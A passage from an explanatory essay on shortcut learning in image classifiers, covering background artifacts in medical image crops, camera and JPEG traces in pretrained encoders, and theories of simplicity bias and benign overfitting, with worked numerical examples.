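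Okonoda and colleagues repeated some of the tests with classes of equal size, but the classes were evidently equal only in training, so the repeats don't settle the matter. For PathMNIST, Inception V3 had a recall of 100% on most of the crops, so it found every cancer image. Its precision, the share of its cancer diagnoses that were right, equalled its accuracy of 81.36%. (The table's column headings appear to be out of order, but the values are consistent only when read this way.) These figures are possible only if the model called every image cancer and 81.36% of the test images were in that class.

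The other networks did a little better on these crops. On the centre crops, VGG16 correctly identified 96.7% of the cancer images. Its accuracy and precision imply that it also correctly identified 21% of the images without cancer. The average of the two rates is 59%, compared with 50% for a network that always gives the same answer. So the crops contained some information, but much less than the network's 82.7% accuracy suggests.

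On ISIC-2018, networks trained on crops reached about 63% but found only 2% to 8% of the cancers. The table's other figures imply that about 62% of the test images showed no cancer, so these networks, too, were giving nearly the same answer for every image. (Another table lists nearly the same numbers as results for BreastMNIST, which must be a mistake.) On ISIC-2019, most crop scores were near 50% or below. On DermaMNIST, crops often scored above 90% even after balancing, but Okonoda and colleagues don't state whether they balanced the test images too. If they didn't, giving the same answer for every image could again explain the result.

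The most robust results come from microscope slides. The IDC scores are at least 13 points higher than always giving the same answer would achieve, and the best BreakHis scores are about 19 points higher. Most networks scored 70% to 80% on the balanced BreakHis test. The PathMNIST results are less stable. Inception V3's score on centre crops fell from 90.1% to 81.4% after balancing.

But a crop from a microscope slide often contains tissue. In the IDC collection, the crop covers 16% of each 50×50-pixel image. Stain colour and cell density can differ between healthy and diseased tissue, even in a square too small for a pathologist to use. Lung scans are centred on the suspicious spot, and Okonoda and colleagues acknowledge that the centre crops may include part of it.

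Some of the information could still be an artifact. The 7,909 BreakHis images come from only 82 patients, about 96 images each. Okonoda and colleagues don't mention keeping each patient's images together when they split them into training and test sets. If images from the same patient were in both sets, a network could have recognised the patient by the shade of the stain.

The study gives little evidence that CNNs can detect cancer from an empty background, but it does show that small pieces of tissue can be informative. The study trained new networks on the crops, so the results don't show what a network trained on whole images uses. One way to find out would be to swap the corners of healthy and diseased images and see whether that network's predictions change.

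### Camera and compression traces in pretrained encoders

Many image programs start from an encoder, a large pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Users often leave the encoder unchanged and build a simple classifier or search tool on top, which then receives any traces the embedding contains. Of the 47 encoders that Ramos and colleagues tested, 16 were CNNs and the rest were transformers. Some were trained on ImageNet labels, some on images without labels, and some, like CLIP, on captioned images.

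To test for compression traces, Ramos and colleagues saved each ImageNet photograph with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose only input is the encoder's embedding, to identify the setting. They did the same for three levels of sharpening and three of resizing. With some of the image-text encoders, the probe exceeded 80% accuracy in all three tests, where guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. An image-text encoder built on ConvNeXt had the highest scores. ConvNeXt networks trained on ImageNet labels also scored high, while encoders trained without labels generally scored lowest.

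Camera settings are harder to test because they correlate with what people photograph. For example, a probe could guess a long focal length from the presence of a bird. Ramos and colleagues therefore masked the central 95% of each image, which leaves a frame about 3 pixels wide in a 224×224 image. They also made sure that no photographer had images in both the training and test sets. The probe still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every image-text encoder, and over 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing among nine manufacturers. Camera traces were therefore present but much weaker than those of compression. Scores were higher without the mask, which suggests that the contents of the images reveal some of the settings.

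To test whether such traces affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues classified photographs by their nearest neighbours, giving each new image the label of the training images with the most similar embeddings. They varied which training images shared the new image's JPEG setting.

Suppose a new owl photograph has a similarity of 0.70 to the owls in the training set and 0.65 to the hawks, and sharing a JPEG setting adds 0.08. The photograph is more similar to the owls if all the training images share its setting (0.78 to 0.73) or if none do (0.70 to 0.65). But if only the hawk images share its setting, it is more similar to the hawks (0.73 to 0.70).

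In the experiments, accuracy was usually only slightly lower when all training images had a different setting from the test image, or when the settings were random. For some encoders, accuracy changed a lot when the setting correlated with the class, and compression had the largest effect. The resizing method mostly made no difference to recognition, even though a probe could detect it in some encoders.

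Ramos and colleagues call these arrangements extreme because they chose different training settings for each test image. The results show what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does. The nearest-neighbour method also counts every part of the embedding, whereas a trained classifier can learn to give a trace little weight. Training doesn't encourage this if the trace predicts the label, as Stojnić and colleagues found when they tied JPEG settings to classes.

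To test the effect of the camera, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with a digital camera. Given one photograph of a scene, a search program had to find the other among pictures of different scenes. With some encoders, it ranked the right photograph first almost every time when the wrong ones came from a different type of camera from the query. When the wrong ones came from the same type as the query, the success rate with such an encoder could fall below 85%. The scenes were the same in both tests, so the type of camera must have caused the difference. The cause may still have been visible, because all but one of the smartphone models were at least four years newer than the digital cameras and may have produced pictures with different colours or contrast.

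An encoder's training affects how strong these traces are. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type transformer with and without random changes to the colour and sharpness of its training images. The changes greatly reduced both the probe's accuracy on processing traces and the effect of those traces on recognition. Camera traces also became weaker, but less consistently. Other factors must also matter, because SigLIP, another image-text encoder, retained less information about compression even though its developers hadn't used strong changes of this kind.

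### Detectors of AI-generated images

Programs that detect AI-generated images are especially prone to this problem, because the differences they look for can be faint traces. Real photographs usually enter a collection as JPEG files, while generated images may never have been compressed. In a collection with this difference, a network could classify every image correctly by labelling it "real" whenever it finds the 8×8 grid. If a website later converts the generated images to JPEG, the same rule would label all of them real. Ramos and colleagues cite *Fake or JPEG?*, a 2024 paper by Patrick Grommelt and others, for evidence that differences in compression can make the test results of such detectors misleading.

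Some detectors of generated images compare a new picture's CLIP embedding with those of known real and generated images. Ramos and colleagues suspect this works for the same reason a probe can predict camera and compression settings from an embedding, but they didn't test this. If they are right, reducing an encoder's sensitivity to traces of such settings would make it better at recognising objects but possibly worse at detecting fakes.

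Methods that researchers tried in 2025 and 2026 on related problems would each solve only part of this one. Woehrer re-saved all training images at random JPEG qualities, and a detector's developers could do the same with real and generated images. The final compression would then be unrelated to the label, but the real photographs would have been compressed twice and the generated ones only once, which can also leave a difference between them. Ramos and colleagues used random blurring, which weakens compression traces but could also erase fine patterns that a generator leaves.

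Removing low frequencies helped Şirin and colleagues' detector with images from an unfamiliar generator. This filtering reduces differences in colour and lighting but leaves fine patterns such as the JPEG grid in place.

Developers can check any detector for a compression shortcut by saving the same test images in several ways. A detector that relies on JPEG's compression grid would label generated images real after JPEG compression, and real photographs fake if they came from uncompressed camera files.

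## Why training favours strong and simple cues

Suppose that a classifier can judge an image by two cues, the shape of the object and the tint of the background. The label y is 1 or −1. The shape has size 1 and agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, so its value is y in those images and −y in the others. The tint has size 3 and agrees with the label in 80% of them, so its value is 3y or −3y. The two cues make their mistakes independently. The classifier computes

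score = w₁ · shape + w₂ · tint,

and its loss on an image is the usual one, which here equals ln(1 + e^(−y·score)).

Both weights start at zero, so every score is 0, and a small rise in y·score would lower the loss at a rate of ½. Averaged over all images, the gradients have these sizes:

- shape: ½ × 1 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45
- tint: ½ × 3 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.90

One step of size 1 sets the weights to 0.45 for the shape and 0.90 for the tint. The shape then shifts the score by 0.45 and the tint shifts it by 3 × 0.90 = 2.7, so the classifier follows the tint wherever the two conflict. It gets 80% of the images right, although using the shape alone would get 95% right.

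A cue's size counts twice, because it multiplies both the gradient and the weight that the gradient produces. The tint is three times as large, so it has a ninefold advantage, which its lower reliability reduces to sixfold. Repetition has the same effect. If the tint had size 1 but appeared in nine pixels, each with its own weight, each weight would become 0.3 and the nine pixels together would add the same 2.7.

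### What longer training changes

After that first step, the loss is 2.35 for an image with the right shape and the wrong tint, and 0.04 for an image with both cues right. The next gradient therefore comes mostly from images with the wrong tint, and it lowers the weight of the tint and raises the weight of the shape. With steps of size 1, the shape overtakes the tint at the fifth step, when the shape adds 1.17 and the tint adds 1.04. In the long run, these contributions approach ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the shape and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for the tint. These limits depend only on how reliable the cues are, since the weights have had time to compensate for the difference in size.

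This correction needs images in which the cues disagree. If both cues were right in every training image, the gradient for the tint would always be three times the gradient for the shape, and the tint would supply nine tenths of the score however long training lasted. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites proofs that linear networks trained on perfectly separable data approach the classifier with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. In this example, that classifier also splits the score nine to one between tint and shape. A few images of cows on a beach can therefore do more to correct a classifier than thousands of extra images of cows on pasture.

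A model with two weights can lower its loss on the exceptions only by relying more on the shape, but a large network can also memorise them.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much a network can memorise. They replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with a random one, so that nothing in the images could predict the labels, and trained standard networks without changing any settings. The table gives accuracies for networks trained without weight decay or altered copies of the images.

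| Network | True labels, training images | True labels, test images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (CNN) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (CNN) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks also fitted images of random pixels, and did so faster than they fitted photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because random images are easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of thing. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network learned 95.20% of about a million labels assigned at random from a thousand classes.

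Zhang and colleagues prove that even a two-layer ReLU network can fit any labels on n images of d numbers each if it has 2n + d weights, or about 103,000 for CIFAR-10. The network first reduces each image to a weighted sum of its pixels, with the weights chosen so that no two images get the same sum. If three images have sums of 1, 2 and 3 and labels of 1, −1 and 1, then three ReLUs that switch on at 0, 1 and 2, with output weights of 1, −3 and 4, give exactly these labels. For the third image, the output is 1×3 − 3×2 + 4×1 = 1. Each further image needs one more ReLU.

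Networks can memorise noise, but that can't help them classify new photographs, so the Inception network's 85.75% test accuracy with real labels (second column of the table) must come from patterns that the training and test images share. Those patterns could still include artifacts. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted the wrong labels perfectly and still learned from the correct ones, though test accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose.

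*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle for classical learning theory. The networks made almost no mistakes on training images with random labels, but they would have made many if training could effectively reach only simple functions. Regularisation doesn't solve the puzzle, because the Inception network achieved most of its test accuracy without it. Adding weight decay and random cropping raised that accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

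### A race between signal and noise

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows when a simple CNN learns a shared pattern and when it memorises noise. Each artificial image has two patches. One patch, in a random position, is yμ, the label y times a fixed pattern μ called the signal. The other is random noise ξ, drawn anew for each image and carrying no information about the label.

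The network applies every filter to both patches. Half the filters add to the score for the class 1 and half add to the score for −1. After each filter comes a steeper version of ReLU, which raises positive responses to a power q greater than 2. Training changes only the filters. A trained filter is again its starting values plus a weighted sum of patches, which here means

filter = starting values + (amount of μ) + (amounts of ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξₙ).

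The amount of μ measures how far the filter has learned the signal. The other amounts measure how far it has memorised each training image. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the network learns the signal if

n · SNR^q > 1, where SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ_p√d).

The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of training images.
- ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
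- d is how many numbers a patch contains.
- σ_p is the standard deviation of each number in the noise patch, so that the whole patch has a length of about σ_p√d.
- SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, compares the two lengths.

The condition compares how quickly a filter learns the signal with how quickly it memorises noise. Every image contains the signal, so all n images push the filter towards μ, while only one pushes it towards a particular noise patch. Starting from small random weights, the filter needs a time proportional to 1/‖μ‖^q to learn the signal and to n/(σ_p√d)^q to memorise a noise patch. It learns the signal first if n · SNR^q is above 1. Whichever it learns first reduces the loss, and the gradient then becomes too small for the other to catch up.

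With q = 3 and 1,000 images, an SNR of 0.2 makes n · SNR³ equal to 8, and the network learns the signal. With an SNR of 0.05 it is 0.125, so the network memorises the noise and would need more than 8,000 images to learn the signal. The training loss becomes as small as desired in both cases, and the difference appears only when the network is tested on new images.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to ordinary ReLU and to data in which a small share p of the labels are wrong. Their condition compares n‖μ‖⁴ with σ_p⁴d, so doubling the strength of the signal is worth 16 times as many images. If n‖μ‖⁴ is larger by a sufficient constant factor, the test error is at most

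p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴ / (C σ_p⁴d)),

where C is a constant. If it is sufficiently smaller, the error is at least p + 0.1. The test labels are wrong equally often, so an error of p means that the network has found the true class every time.

A network can classify new images accurately even though it has memorised wrong training labels, which theorists call benign overfitting. This is possible because the noise in a new image hardly resembles any noise the network has memorised. Two random patches of 10,000 numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.01. A filter can therefore contain enough of one patch to determine the network's answer for that training image, yet barely respond to the noise in any other.

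"Signal" in these theorems means whatever comes with the label in every image. If every horse photograph had a watermark, the watermark would be part of μ, and learning it would count as a success. Collecting more photographs with the same watermark would make the network more likely to learn it. The theory explains why a network can ignore random noise and still depend on an artifact.

Later work varies the task and the training procedure:

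- *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* covers tasks in which the best classifier isn't linear, because the label depends on how two patterns combine.
- *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) studies how adding label noise during training can help when the signal is weak.
- *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) and *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) apply the same analysis to private training, which adds random noise to the gradients to protect the people in the data. The second gives conditions under which noise memorisation that occurs in ordinary training also occurs in private training.

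### Small mixtures left in the weights

A filter that has learned a useful pattern may also contain traces of many others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, attribute some adversarial perturbations to these traces. They assume that every image is a combination of a few patterns, typically about k, plus noise. The patterns come from a large set of d patterns, all at right angles to each other. Each pattern counts for or against the class, and the label depends on the total.

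They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network gives many units weights of roughly this form:

weights = one pattern + (k/d) × (a mixture of all the other patterns).

The pattern a unit learns depends on its random starting weights. If they lean slightly towards one pattern, training keeps moving them in that direction. Gradient descent also mixes in other patterns, because each step adds whatever correlates with the label on average, and every pattern in the set correlates with it a little.

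Suppose there are 10,000 patterns and each image contains 20 of them, so that k/d is 0.002. Ignoring constants, the mixture responds to an ordinary image of length 1 with about 0.002, because the image contains few patterns and some push up while others push down. An adversary can change all 10,000 patterns slightly, each in the direction that hurts most. A perturbation of length 0.2 changes each pattern by only 0.002, but the mixture responds with 0.002 × 10,000 × 0.002 = 0.04, which is 20 times its response to the image, even though the perturbation is one fifth as long. The perturbation also pushes the units in the same wrong direction, so their errors add up.

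The proof shows that the mixtures remain even with unlimited training images and weight decay. A robust network would fit the data equally well, but ordinary training doesn't remove the mixtures because ordinary images hardly activate them. Adversarial training does remove them, which Allen-Zhu and Li call feature purification, and it changes the weights only slightly. They report the same pattern in AlexNet and a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where most units' weights before and after adversarial training were highly correlated (for example, 0.8). Pictures synthesised for deeper units also became cleaner, showing, for example, a car without the clutter around it.

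A mixture of this kind can make a unit look noisy and leave it open to attack while adding almost nothing to accuracy on ordinary images, unlike the useful non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. The theory predicts that adversarial training will barely reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but the adversarially trained network of Yin and colleagues lost 9 percentage points, so the theory probably covers only part of what adversarial training does in practice.

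### What makes a cue easy

In the two-cue model, a cue is easy to learn if it is large. Other accounts define ease differently.

**Simplicity bias.** Shah and colleagues measure how simple a cue is by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that cue alone. The boundary needs only one piece if all low values of the cue belong to one class and all high values to the other. It needs four if the values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes.

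Shah and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with one simple cue and 49 complex (five-band) cues, each enough to predict the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple cue. Scrambling it reduced performance to guessing, while scrambling all 49 complex cues had no effect on the predictions. Without the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and classified perfectly. Shah and colleagues also prove that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on data with a simple cue and a three-band cue, the weights for the simple cue grow and those for the three-band cue stay close to their starting values. This holds even if the simple cue separates the classes by a much smaller distance.

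The networks preferred the simple cue even when it was less reliable. In another dataset, it could classify only 95% of the examples, while every seven-band cue could classify all of them. The networks still ignored the complex cues and reached 94% to 95% accuracy on new examples. They reached 98% to almost 100% on the training examples, which suggests that they memorised most of those the simple cue couldn't classify. Unlike the two-weight model, these larger networks were not corrected by the exceptions.

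Networks trained by gradient descent first learn functions that change slowly as the input changes, then learn faster-changing ones. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues described this tendency, called spectral bias, in 2019. If the target is a slow wave plus a fast one, the network fits the slow wave first.

In spectral bias, frequency describes how quickly a network's output changes with its input, not how fine the detail in the image is. A filter that detects a one-pixel checkerboard responds to the finest detail an image can hold, but its output rises steadily as the checkerboard gets stronger, so it is a low-frequency function. Spectral bias therefore doesn't imply that networks learn smooth shading more readily than fine texture. This may be why the ResNet18 of Wang and colleagues could learn a class marked by high spatial frequencies first.

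In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a cue predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call its **availability**. A cue is more available if it is stronger or repeated more often, and less available if the network must undo several nonlinear steps to recover it. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, and defined shortcut bias as how much more the network relied on the more available cue than that classifier did.

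When two cues were equally reliable, networks relied more on the more available one. If it was much more available, they relied more on it even when it was less reliable. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in ReLU networks than in linear ones. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet18 relied too much on the larger shape, consistent with Wolff and Wolff's earlier finding on pixel counts.

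Linear models showed little bias. This is consistent with the two-cue example, because the cues sometimes disagreed in both cases, and when cues disagree, longer training removes the effect of size. Hermann and colleagues also prove that very wide two-layer networks have the bias if they use ReLUs but not if they are linear. The proof relies on approximations, including that the data vary very little within each class.

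The three accounts often agree, because a strong cue that needs one threshold is easy by any of these definitions. They differ for a faint cue with one threshold and a strong cue with several bands:

| Account | Faint cue, one threshold | Strong cue, several bands |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | wins, because strength isn't part of the definition | ignored, even if it is more reliable |
| Spectral bias | easy, because the answer changes only once | easier the stronger it is, because stretching the bands makes the answer change more slowly |
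| Availability | loses ground because it is faint | gains from its strength, but the network must do more work to use it |

The accounts also differ on how a cue's reliability matters. Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest an all-or-nothing choice between cues, whereas Hermann and colleagues found a gradual trade-off between availability and reliability. Spectral bias concerns only the order in which a network learns patterns, not whether it later drops the early ones.

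Size alone does not easily explain why the networks relied on the single pixel that Malhotra and colleagues added to the images rather than on a far larger object. Simplicity bias fits this result better, but the pixel was also the more reliable cue, so the experiment can't show which account is right.

### From small models to deep networks

The exact thresholds in these theorems don't carry over to real networks. With q = 3, Cao and colleagues assume that d is at least on the order of m⁴n⁴, where m is the number of filters for each class. For 1,000 images and a single filter, that is a trillion numbers per patch, while a whole colour photograph of 224×224 pixels has about 150,000. Kou and colleagues assume that d grows only with n², which is still at least a million. Real photographs of owls also have no single μ whose length could be measured, because owls differ in pose, size and lighting.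 Deep networks also build features from earlier ones, which a network with one trained layer can't do.

It is also unclear what counts as a cue in a photograph. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The paper gives one, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

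Experiments on deep networks better support the direction of the effect. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above each photograph, a zero for cars and a one for trucks. ResNet50 and three other deep CNNs relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Simplicity bias is therefore not limited to small networks, but the digits are as artificial as a planted pixel.

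The texture collections used by Şirin and colleagues are closer to ordinary use, and removing low frequencies raised accuracy even on images from the same source. They point out that Shah's team had shown this kind of harm only with toy data and a simple network. Şirin and colleagues found similar results with other optimisers and training settings, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one particular choice of these. However, its size depends heavily on the data, and it almost disappeared on CIFAR-10.

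Networks do not always ignore harder cues completely. When Malhotra and colleagues left their pixel out of a tenth of the training images, the network still learned a good deal about the objects.
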